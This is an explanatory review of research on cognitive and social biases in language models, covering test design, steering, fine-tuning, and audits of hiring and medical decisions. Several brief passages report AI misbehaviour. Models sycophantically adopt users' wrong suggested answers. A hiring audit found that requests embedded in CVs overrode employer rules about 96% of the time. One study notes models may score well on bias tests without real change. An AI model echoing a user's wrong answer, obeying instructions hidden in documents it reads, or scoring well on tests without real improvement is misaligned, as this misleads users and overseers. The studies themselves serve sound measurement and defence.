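An experiment can avoid this problem by varying the amount of reasoning, but setting a token limit doesn't guarantee that the amount changes. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 tokens under all three, while DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lowest limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 used more tokens as the limit rose, but averaged no more than 620. The finding that extra reasoning did not reduce judgement bias therefore applies only to the fairly small amounts the models used.

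### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on what causes the bias.

| Problem | Remedy to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours a position or label | Run every order and combine the answers | Whether the model still has a preference based on content |
| A name, a group or the user's opinion affects the decision | Withhold it | Whether other details reveal it, or the decision needs it |
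| An irrelevant number or remark affects the answer | Remove it, by hand if possible | Whether rewriting has changed the facts |
| The model combines probabilities badly | Ask for written arithmetic | Whether accuracy improves on less tidy problems |
| Different descriptions of the same facts change the choice | State the facts in a standard form | Whether the new form favours one choice |
| The model follows a stereotype in word lists | Turn reasoning on | Whether its decisions about people improve too |

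If a researcher tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the lowest bias score, that score will be partly due to luck. The chosen prompt therefore needs to be tested on scenarios that were not used to choose it. These should include new topics as well as new wordings, because a warning written for salary estimates may not help with medical ones.

The test should also include ordinary cases without a biasing cue, and cases in which the cue points to the right answer. Suppose a remedy raises accuracy from 60% to 90% on questions with a misleading cue but lowers it from 95% to 90% on ordinary questions. If one question in 20 has a misleading cue, overall accuracy falls from 93.25% to 90%. The remedy raises overall accuracy only if more than one question in seven has such a cue. For decisions about people, the researcher should also check individual scenarios for reversed gaps, because biases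 for and against the same group can average out to zero.

Finally, the benefit has to justify the extra computation. A one-line warning adds almost none. Running two options in both orders doubles the number of requests, as does rewriting every prompt once. Each full round of stepwise rewriting takes three requests before the model answers the question. Reasoning adds tokens to every answer, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 1,600 per request in Kraishan's experiment. Deleting a name with an ordinary program takes much less computation and slightly shortens the prompt.

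## Reducing bias by changing the model

The control and treatment prompts that measure a bias can also help to reduce it. Researchers can record how a model's internal activity differs between the two prompts, then counteract that difference while the model runs. This requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can rarely do it with commercial models. Researchers can also fine-tune a model to answer the treatment prompt as it answers the control prompt.

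### From two prompts to a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has 80. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researcher picks a layer, runs many pairs of prompts, and records the activations at the last token of each prompt. The mean difference is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{\text{treatment}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{\text{control}}$$

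where $h_i$ is the list of activations for prompt $i$. If we think of each list as a point in space, $v$ is the direction from the average control prompt to the average treatment prompt.

A linear probe tests whether the activations also distinguish individual prompts. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

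$$P(\text{treatment}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on some of the pairs and tests the probe on the rest, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Activation steering then changes the activations while the model generates its answer:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 6) under the treatment prompts and (2, 2) under the control prompts. The difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling it to a length of 1. Steering with a strength of 2 would move an activation of (5, 6) to (3.8, 4.4), closer to the control average. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025), which used the older model GPT-2 Large, takes the difference the other way round and adds it, which has the same effect.

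A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about the prompt, but not that this information affects the answer. Steering tests whether it does, although any large change to the activations may alter what the model writes.

### Four families of bias

*CogBias* applied all of these steps to four families of bias, using an existing dataset for each. The researchers first tested the behaviour of three models. They also measured the effect of debiasing prompts, such as an instruction to rely only on objective facts. The last column of the table gives the prompts' average effect in percentage points.

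| Family | Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Effect of debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Average shift in an estimate after a biasing cue | −4.3 points | −7.7 points | −2.7 points | −4.4 (accuracy) |
| Information processing | Choices that depended on the order of two items | 30% | 56% | 66% | −1.1 (accuracy) |
| Social | Correct answers of "cannot be determined" | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% | +5.9 (accuracy) |
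| Response | Choices of the first option (36.8% by chance) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% | +40.5 (position independence) |

The judgement family used Malberg and colleagues' 30 biases, which push answers in different directions, so large effects can cancel out in the average shift. The debiasing prompt also affected these biases differently, raising accuracy by 6.6 points for the framing effect but lowering it by 21.0 points for hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards.

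"Accuracy" for this family means matching the answer the model gave without the biasing cue. A debiasing prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything would therefore lower its accuracy even if the cue had no more influence than before. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points, so the prompt failed to restore the original answers, but it did not necessarily strengthen the biases.

The large improvement in response bias is also uncertain. Position independence is

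$$1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

where $p$ is how often the model chooses the first option. In the example that the researchers give, the debiasing prompt says that the options are in random order, and it also lists them in a different order. Suppose a model always chooses "get better", whatever its position. If that option always comes first, the model scores 0. If the order of three options is random, it chooses the first a third of the time and scores 0.67, although its preference hasn't changed. Some of the 40.5 points may therefore come from shuffling the options.

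### What the probes detected

The researchers trained probes on Llama and Qwen, the two models with open weights. In their first design, the control prompts contained a debiasing instruction and the treatment prompts did not. The probes were equally accurate for all 30 judgement biases, and more than 99% accurate even in the earliest layers, where a model has processed little meaning. The researchers concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction rather than the bias.

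Each prompt then received a passage headed "Reasoning Guidance", and the two passages had the same number of tokens. For position bias, one passage said that options listed first "may deserve closer consideration", and the other said that order "does not reliably indicate option quality". Both mentioned the same shortcut, but only the first encouraged the model to use it. Each family had between 214 and 3,000 pairs.

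Accuracy averaged 97.8% across the two models and all layers. It was 99.8% for judgement, 99.2% for response, 98.2% for information processing and 93.9% for social bias. The new design rules out the possibility that the probes only detected whether an instruction was present.

But the two passages still used different words. Three of the four discouraging passages in the researchers' examples contain "do not reliably" or "does not reliably", and so does part of the fourth. A probe could score well by detecting this phrase without detecting any bias. The researchers had treated high accuracy in early layers as a warning sign, and it persisted in the new design. For judgement biases, the average accuracy over 80 layers was 99.82%. Since no layer can exceed 100%, even the worst layer must have reached at least 85.6%. The best layer for social bias in Llama was layer 2.

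These accuracies measure how well a probe identifies which passage the model read. A stronger test would give the model the same instructions every time and check whether the probe predicts which answers will be biased. Testing the probe on paraphrases that avoid the repeated phrases would also help.

### Steering and its side effects

For each family, the researchers tested 31 strengths at three layers on 100 prompts to find the best way to steer each model. The best settings cut the bias score, the share of answers classified as biased, by 26% to 32%.

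The steered models were then tested on 25 benchmarks of other abilities, including medicine, reasoning and general knowledge. Llama lost less than one point on average, while Qwen lost up to 19.0. However, most of these tests used much weaker steering than the settings that produced the main reductions in bias.

| Family | Llama: strength in bias test | Llama: strength in ability test | Llama: change in ability | Qwen: strength in bias test | Qwen: strength in ability test | Qwen: change in ability |
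|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 2.6 | 0.1 | +0.1 points | 3.0 | 2.2 | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | +0.3 points | 3.0 | 1.8 | −10.8 points |
| Social | 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 points | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 points |
| Response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 points | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.1 points |

At a strength of 0.1, steering reduced Llama's bias by only 5% to 9%, so the results don't show that Llama can lose more than a quarter of its bias and still keep its abilities. Qwen's score on one medical exam fell by 50.5 points.

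An earlier trial suggests how severe the damage can be. The researchers asked the model ten very easy questions, such as the capital of France. Accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. Strengths of 3 to 8 eliminated all measured bias, but only because the model could no longer answer the questions.

The researchers also steered the models in 100 random directions, at a strength of 1.5. If $v$ represented a bias, subtracting it should have worked better than steering at random. It did not work significantly better in any of the eight combinations of model and family. For judgement biases in Llama, the score fell by 0.121 with the learned direction and 0.111 with random ones. The learned direction had a larger average effect than random ones in five combinations and a smaller one in three. A direction learned from one family also worked about as well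 on the other families.

The researchers still argue that the learned directions capture something about bias, but their evidence, an overall advantage of 1.6%, is weak. Random disturbance explains most of the reduction, and it could also explain why steering had similar effects on Llama and Qwen even though their learned directions had almost nothing in common.

### Making a model more aware of race

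Steering can also add a concept that a model has overlooked. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines why a chatbot may reject a racial stereotype when asked about it but reproduce it in a word association test. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. In each pair, one prompt asked the model to assign "black" and "white" to two words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", and the other asked whether it agreed that black was more related to one word and white to the other.

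In Llama 3 70B, post-training reduced agreement with stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. But the share of stereotyped word assignments rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no bias. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the post-trained model followed the stereotype 38.5% of the time.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the post-trained model was treating "black" and "white" as colours. To test this on the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations for these words into a new prompt that asked whether an unnamed word referred to race or colour. The score was the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". It was 0.188 for the word association prompts, almost the same as for prompts that explicitly mentioned colours (0.189), and −0.345 for names. The base model's score for the word association prompts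 was close to zero (−0.022).

They then made the post-trained 8B model more aware of race in two ways:

- **Changing activations.** They recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the word association prompts. Stereotyped assignments fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The change worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.
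- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race. Stereotyped assignments fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, or by 54.9 percentage points. Training only the early layers worked about as well, while training only the late layers reduced the rate to 58.7%.

The fine-tuned model was much closer to 50%, though it leaned slightly the other way. Training the early layers also reduced agreement with explicit stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%. The model failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, up from 0.7%. Training all layers raised that rate to 16.8%.

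Sun and colleagues propose that recognising race activates what the model learned in post-training about avoiding prejudice. The activation experiment supports this, because it added no new information about discrimination. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret, because some training examples may have taught the model to look for discrimination as well as to read the words as races. One training answer says that Black and white employees experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". A comparison with examples that mention race but not unfairness would separate these effects.

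The result also depends on the double meaning of "black" and "white", which complicated Bai and colleagues' word test too. Sun and colleagues count a stereotyped assignment as biased because someone could reasonably interpret it as racial. The remedy may do little to reduce bias in a hiring decision where the model already recognises the applicants' races.

### Trying to remove a concept

Training a model to ignore race is the opposite approach. Sun and colleagues argue against it but did not test it. The nearest comparison is *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025), which tried to remove directions for race, gender, religion and profession from ten small models.

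To find the direction for race, they compared activations for phrases such as "Black person" and "White person". They then removed the part of each activation that lay along that direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

where $v$ has a length of 1. Ordinary steering subtracts the same amount every time, while this method subtracts more when the activation lies further along the direction. With $\alpha$ set to 1, it removes that part completely. Chand and colleagues applied it either to the second-to-last layer or to the last five. They also tested debiasing prompts and BiasEdit, a method that changes some of the model's weights.

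Each test item has a stereotyped continuation, one that contradicts the stereotype and an unrelated one. The overall score is

$$L \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100 - S)}{50}$$

where $L$ is how often the model prefers a relevant continuation to the unrelated one, and $S$ is how often it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. If $L$ is 90 and $S$ is 60, the score is 72. If a remedy improves $S$ to 55 but lowers $L$ to 80, the score is still 72, because the gain in fairness and the loss of coherence cancel out.

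The overall score improved significantly on the targeted bias in only 20.6% of 160 experiments. It worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests on other biases. When the target was race, the average score fell by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession. The score can also fall because the model becomes less coherent, so a lower score doesn't always mean more stereotyping.

Removing the direction from one layer reduced the preference for the targeted stereotype in 35% of runs, and removing it from five layers did so in 42.5%. A change with random effects would reduce the preference about half the time. BiasEdit reduced it in 72.5% of runs, but its effects varied the most, and its training examples came from the same benchmark as the test.

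These results are evidence against removing a concept from the last layers of a small model. They don't show whether making a model more aware of race reduces bias better than making it less aware, because Sun and colleagues used a different test and found that early layers mattered most. A fair comparison would add the concept in one condition and remove it in another, using the same layers and prompts.

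### Training on matched prompts

Fine-tuning can use matched prompts without first finding a direction in the model's internal representations. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer ordinary questions with step-by-step reasoning. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer, and trained the model to give its original response. This method needs no answer key because it trains for consistency, but it also reinforces the original answer if that answer was wrong.

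Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggested. They also trained a comparison model on ordinary prompts and its own responses to them, to measure the effect of extra training alone.

The researchers tested the models on new question sets and on eight biases they had left out of training. For most biases, the score is how often a model chose a particular wrong answer with the cue, minus how often it chose that answer without the cue. For "Are you sure?" and position bias, the score is how often the model changed its answer.

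| Bias | Before training | Comparison training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Black squares mark the answers in earlier examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Prompt includes a wrong argument | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two responses changes | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| *Average of the eight biases left out of training* | 43% | 38% | 27% |

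The average fell by 16 points, and the comparison suggests that about 5 of them came from extra training alone. The remaining improvement is good evidence that the model learned something more general than ignoring one kind of remark. It did not learn to ignore position, perhaps because in that case there was no added text to ignore.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, but *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method on Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. The method made the models less likely to accept a user's wrong answer without lowering their accuracy on ordinary exam questions. Training each model on its own responses generally worked better than training it on old responses from GPT-3.5.

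Irpan and colleagues also trained the activations directly. Their method minimises the average of

$$\left\|h_{\text{with cue}} - h_{\text{without cue}}\right\|^2$$

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. The activations without the cue come from the original model and stay fixed. This reduced sycophancy about as much as training on responses. In Gemma 3 4B, however, training on responses moved the two sets of activations further apart. A model can therefore become less biased without its activity under the two prompts becoming more alike.

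The researchers compared both methods with direct preference optimisation, which trained the model to prefer the response it gave without the cue over the one it gave with the cue. This worked very well on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but was the least effective method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user's suggestion was always wrong in both the training and the sycophancy test, so a model that learned to avoid any suggested answer would have done well.

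### Teaching a model to question a stereotype

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, trained models on counterexamples instead. They adapted five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people:

| Exercise | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Why the stereotype is unfair, and a neutral alternative |
| Counter-stereotypical imaging | A description of someone who contradicts it |
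| Individuation | Details about the person, in place of the group |
| Perspective-taking | The situation from that person's point of view |
| Positive contact | A good experience with a member of the group |

For example, one response to the claim that women are too emotional to lead describes Jacinda Ardern's leadership of New Zealand during several crises. A model has no personal experience to recall for the last exercise, so it has to invent one.

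Raj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B on sets of 500 such examples and 100 ordinary ones. They also had models revise their own first answers by applying an exercise to them, with and without the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone produced small and inconsistent improvements on five bias benchmarks, and revision helped much more. Fine-tuning with revision ranked best on the smallest model, but revision alone ranked best on the other two, so fine-tuning added little for the larger models.

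To test for wider effects, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples about gender and measured other social biases, such as those about race and religion. These biases fell by up to 14.8%, although the paper also gives this figure in percentage points. Unlike the interventions Chand and colleagues tested, this training seems to have had helpful effects beyond its target. This may be because the examples taught a procedure that applies to any group.

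All five exercises worked about equally well, so it is unclear whether their psychological content matters. Any instruction to reconsider an answer might have a similar effect, and an equally long revision prompt with no psychological content would test this. Accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks mostly did not fall, but the main bias tests used multiple-choice questions or fixed sentences. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have become better at producing answers that score well on these tests without changing how they process information about people.

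## Checking that a lower bias score means better decisions

A lower bias score means that a remedy has improved a model's answers to one set of test questions. These questions are usually short, invented and in English, and they are often multiple-choice. In practice, an employer or hospital writes its own instructions for the model and gives it long documents, and a person then acts on the output. A follow-up test should resemble that use as closely as possible.

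| Typical laboratory test | Follow-up test |
|---|---|
| Short invented items | The documents, instructions and tools the model will have in use |
| A forced choice | Every option the real system has, such as a tie or a referral to a person |
| A bias score alone | Bias and accuracy measured on the same cases |
| One language | Every language the users write in |
| An answer that nobody acts on | The final decision, after a person has seen the answer |
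| A score of zero as the target | The people or system that the model would replace |

There is some direct evidence that short tests can mislead. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) gave seven models three artificial tests of gender stereotypes about jobs, such as whether "he" or "she" was more likely to follow "accountant is". They then had the same models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners, and scored the sex of the characters in each job.

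The middle of the three Llama 2 sizes was the least biased on all three artificial tests, but in only two of nine comparisons on the writing tasks, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also conflicted between the writing tasks, so even a realistic test may only be informative about its own task. Seven old models are too few to show that short tests never predict behaviour in use, but these results are a reason not to assume that they do.

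### Hiring with simple and realistic prompts

Hiring is the best-studied case. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview applicants. They used real CVs from information technology and changed only the race and sex that the name suggested. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With simple prompts, these instructions seemed to work, and the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was close to zero.

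The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. When these commercial models had to explain their reasoning first, the gaps disappeared, but they came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

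The cause of the gap is still unknown. Meta's description mentions diversity, but when Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases, the gap stayed about the same size. They also found bias when they removed the names and added membership of a university's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

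Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. For 63 CVs, changing the applicant's apparent race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Changing the model's activations worked better than instructions. Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and sex, then applied

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v - b)\,v$$

where $v$ is the direction, with a length of 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If activations average 5 along the direction for one group and 1 for the other, every activation is set to 3. The gap fell below 2.5 points in every setting they tested. Chand and colleagues had much less success when they removed such directions completely from the last layers of small models. Karvonen and Marks changed every layer, and they found that removing the directions completely badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

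The edit lowered scores on a general-knowledge exam by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. But the exam does not test whether the edited model still picks the best applicants. Most of the prompts had no detailed job description, so there was no clear standard for judging which applicants were best.

Real documents also bring risks that a bias test does not cover. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of four models using 210 CVs and 14 job descriptions, found that requests written into a CV overrode the employer's rules about 96% of the time. Clearly separating the rules from the CV in the prompt cut this to below 6%.

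### Models that look fair because they can't choose

A screening system that rejects everyone has no gap in acceptance rates between groups. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant work experience.

To measure both properties together, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of CVs with a known right answer. They started with a CV that met every requirement in a real job advertisement, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, so that one candidate was clearly better. Other pairs had the same qualifications and differed only in wording and in signs of race and sex, so the right answer was a tie. They also repeated the test with anonymised CVs that people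 had posted on Reddit. The table gives results for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Picks the better candidate, invented CVs | Picks the better candidate, real CVs | Declares equal candidates tied, invented CVs | Declares equal candidates tied, real CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 92% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 81% | 37% | 66% |
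| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 43% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 66% | 18% | 50% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks as fair as GPT-5 when judged only on equal candidates. But it also declared ties when one candidate was better, and these unnecessary ties made up 94% of its errors. An employer who chose a model by its fairness score could get one that misses most of the differences between real applicants. All five models were worse at picking the better candidate from real CVs than from invented ones.

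Castleman and colleagues did not give the same pairs to recruiters, so the results can't show whether a model would choose better than the people it replaced.

### Comparing models with people

A field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters provides a human baseline for racial bias in hiring. They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, which called back applicants with typically white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the method to test 14 models, each on about 24,000 pairs of identical applicants.

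GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, had no clear gap. Most of the models had a smaller gap than the employers, although usually in the opposite direction. The apparent reversal over time depends on a single old model. The prompts also included only basic facts about the job and required a one-word answer, and Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that larger gaps could appear in real use.

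An average gap can also hide how often the name changes the answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out, which left a gap of only 3 points. An applicant who loses an interview because of a name is still harmed, even if another applicant gains one.

A person who makes the final decision may not correct a biased recommendation. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they worked alone, but followed a biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time. A test that examines only the model's answers would miss this effect.

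Comparing models with people can also reveal biases unrelated to a person's social group. In *AI–AI bias*, published in PNAS, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films based on their descriptions. Both descriptions were of the same item, but a person wrote one and a model wrote the other. A model might choose a description because it was better, so the researchers also asked people to choose. The table shows how often models and people preferred the machine-written description.

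| Item | Writer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The models preferred machine-written text more often than people did in five of the six comparisons, and the difference was by far the largest for products. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. The participants were also research assistants rather than real customers, and the models are now old.

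Position bias may have made the models' preference for machine-written text look weaker than it was. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so automatic picks of the first item would land on the machine-written text half the time and pull the overall rate toward 50%. Suppose a model picks the first item automatically in 80% of trials and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the rest. Its overall rate of picking machine-written text would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

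If the same preference applies to job applications, people who don't use a chatbot to write theirs would be at a disadvantage. Removing names would not help, because the bias comes from the writing style.

### Word associations and medical decisions

A study of medical stereotypes shows how much a model's score on a bias test can differ from the bias in its decisions. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models medical versions of the Word Association Test and the Relative Decision Test. The 24 sets of questions covered race, gender, religion, wealth and education, health conditions, and types of healthcare. In one decision task, the model wrote short profiles of a white patient and a Black patient, then said which was more likely to follow treatment.

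On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum, the average was 0.38 for associations and 0.33 for decisions. The averages were similar, but the two scores differed widely in some categories. For wealth and education, the association score was 0.56 and the decision score only 0.12. For religion, the association score was 0.18, but the decision score was 0.40, the highest of any category. A hospital that used the association scores to decide which biases to fix first would have left religion until almost last.

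Jia and colleagues state that stronger associations predicted more discriminatory decisions, but their figures show the opposite. For gender, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 0.055, which would lower a 50% chance to about 5%. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the same increase multiplied the odds by 2.68. Jia and colleagues suggest that obvious stereotypes trigger the models' safety training, which prevents a biased decision. They did not test this, and a variable coded in the wrong direction could produce the same pattern.

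One of the remedies was to have GPT-4o review and correct DeepSeek-V3's word lists, which lowered the average association score by 0.474. The researchers measured this improvement only on the word lists, so it is not evidence that decisions became fairer.

The patients in the main experiment were also imaginary. In a smaller check, Jia and colleagues changed the demographic labels in real, anonymised hospital records and reported a bias rate of 90% in GPT-4o's recommendations. This check is closer to practice, but it would be more useful if doctors also judged which recommendations were medically right.

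### The same questions in three languages

Most tests of judgement bias are in English. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave three questions to 169 people and three models in English, Hebrew and Russian. They asked whether R is more common as the first or third letter of a word, and whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. The third question was a version of the card puzzle in which an airline agent must check that everyone flying abroad shows a passport. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English, Hebrew and Russian, in that order.

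| Question | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of R | 24, 24, 36 | 59, 71, 94 | 72, 72, 43 | 95, 100, 70 |
| "Yes" or "no" | 28, 67, 19 | 3, 84, 92 | 19, 100, 100 | 34, 98, 30 |
| Passport check | 19, 29, 49 | 84, 88, 45 | 93, 95, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

GPT-4o got the passport check right 84% of the time in English and 45% in Russian, although the logic is the same in both languages. A company that tested it only in English would have missed the problem.

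The "yes" or "no" results are harder to interpret because translation changed the question. "No" is the more common word in English and Hebrew, but "yes" is more common in Russian. The Hebrew word for "no" also means "not", which makes the right answer easier to guess. Each percentage comes from 53 to 58 answers to a single question, so the study can't show that a model is generally more biased in one language than another. Some biases do seem to carry over between languages, since Jia and colleagues found a correlation above 0.84 between association scores in Chinese and English.

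### Why less bias need not mean better decisions

Even a realistic test leaves open whether a bias is worth removing. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question the usual assumption that it is. With one step that they leave mostly implicit, their argument runs as follows:

1. Many judgement biases come from shortcuts that work well in most situations.
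2. Removing a useful shortcut can therefore make some decisions worse. (This is the implicit step.)
3. Whether a shortcut is useful depends on the situation and on which outcomes people want, so someone has to choose which biases to keep.
4. A lower bias score is therefore not enough to show that a model makes better decisions.

Psychologists have long argued that shortcuts can be useful. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that they can help people decide in complex or uncertain conditions. Dentella and colleagues give the example of a doctor who describes a treatment positively because the alternatives are worse, which gives the patient useful information. In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that some shortcuts also make models' decisions more efficient. But people rely on shortcuts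 partly because their time and memory are limited. A model has different limits, so a shortcut that helps people may not help a model.

There is some evidence that removing a bias can lower accuracy, though the accuracy scores in *CogBias* measure agreement with the model's answers without the biasing cue, not correctness. A debiasing prompt lowered these scores from 82.4% to 62.8% on the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. On mental accounting, or treating money differently depending on where it came from, they fell from 33.4% to 16.8%. *CogBias* suggests that the prompt interfered with useful shortcuts.

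Reducing bias does not always harm a model's other abilities. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports a training method that raised accuracy on a large set of bias tests from 42.4% to 67.6% without lowering general performance, although some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. On Llama 3.1 8B, the revision method that Raj and colleagues tested preserved reasoning accuracy, while another method, DebiasLLMs, reached a similar level of bias but sharply lowered reasoning accuracy.

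The claim that someone has to choose whose values to follow is strongest for moral questions. Dentella and colleagues describe a self-driving car that can either hit three pedestrians or swerve and hit one. A car with a bias towards inaction would not swerve, but programming it to swerve is also a moral choice. The claim is much weaker when a question has a right answer. Correcting a model that ignores base rates requires Bayes' rule, and nobody has to decide whose values to follow.

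Some biases can't be defended in this way. If a program shuffles two CVs, their order contains no information about the applicants, so no employer could benefit from a model that prefers the first. *Can AI Judge You?* found that order still significantly changed which CV the models chose. Likewise, if two applicants are identical except for their names, preferring one can't lead to a better hire. Dentella and colleagues, whose argument is about judgement biases, accept that developers should reduce social stereotypes as far as possible.

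They extend it to response biases such as the yes-no bias. This extension is less convincing, because a shortcut that produces contradictory advice doesn't help anyone decide.

### When a remedy costs accuracy

A remedy for an indefensible bias can still do more harm than good. Suppose a clinic uses a model to decide which of 1,000 patients need an urgent appointment. The patients fall into two groups of 500, each with 50 urgent cases. The bias score is the difference between the groups in the share of urgent cases that the model refers. A remedy halves this score but lowers accuracy.

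| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases referred, group A | 45 of 50 (90%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Urgent cases referred, group B | 35 of 50 (70%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Bias score | 20 points | 10 points |
| Urgent cases missed | 20 | 11 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 90 | 126 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 86.3% |

Accuracy counts every error equally, but missing an urgent case is usually worse than making an unnecessary referral. The remedy prevents 9 missed cases and adds 36 unnecessary referrals, so it reduces total harm if a missed case is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If an unnecessary referral counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 2, the remedy raises total harm from 130 to 148 units. If a missed case counts as 10, the remedy lowers it from 290 to 236.

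Suppose another remedy halves the bias score by referring fewer urgent cases from group A, 40 instead of 45, and changes nothing else. Its bias score is the same as the first remedy's, and its accuracy is higher, at 88.5%. But it misses five more urgent cases than the original model and helps no one in group B, so patients are worse off however much harm an unnecessary referral does.
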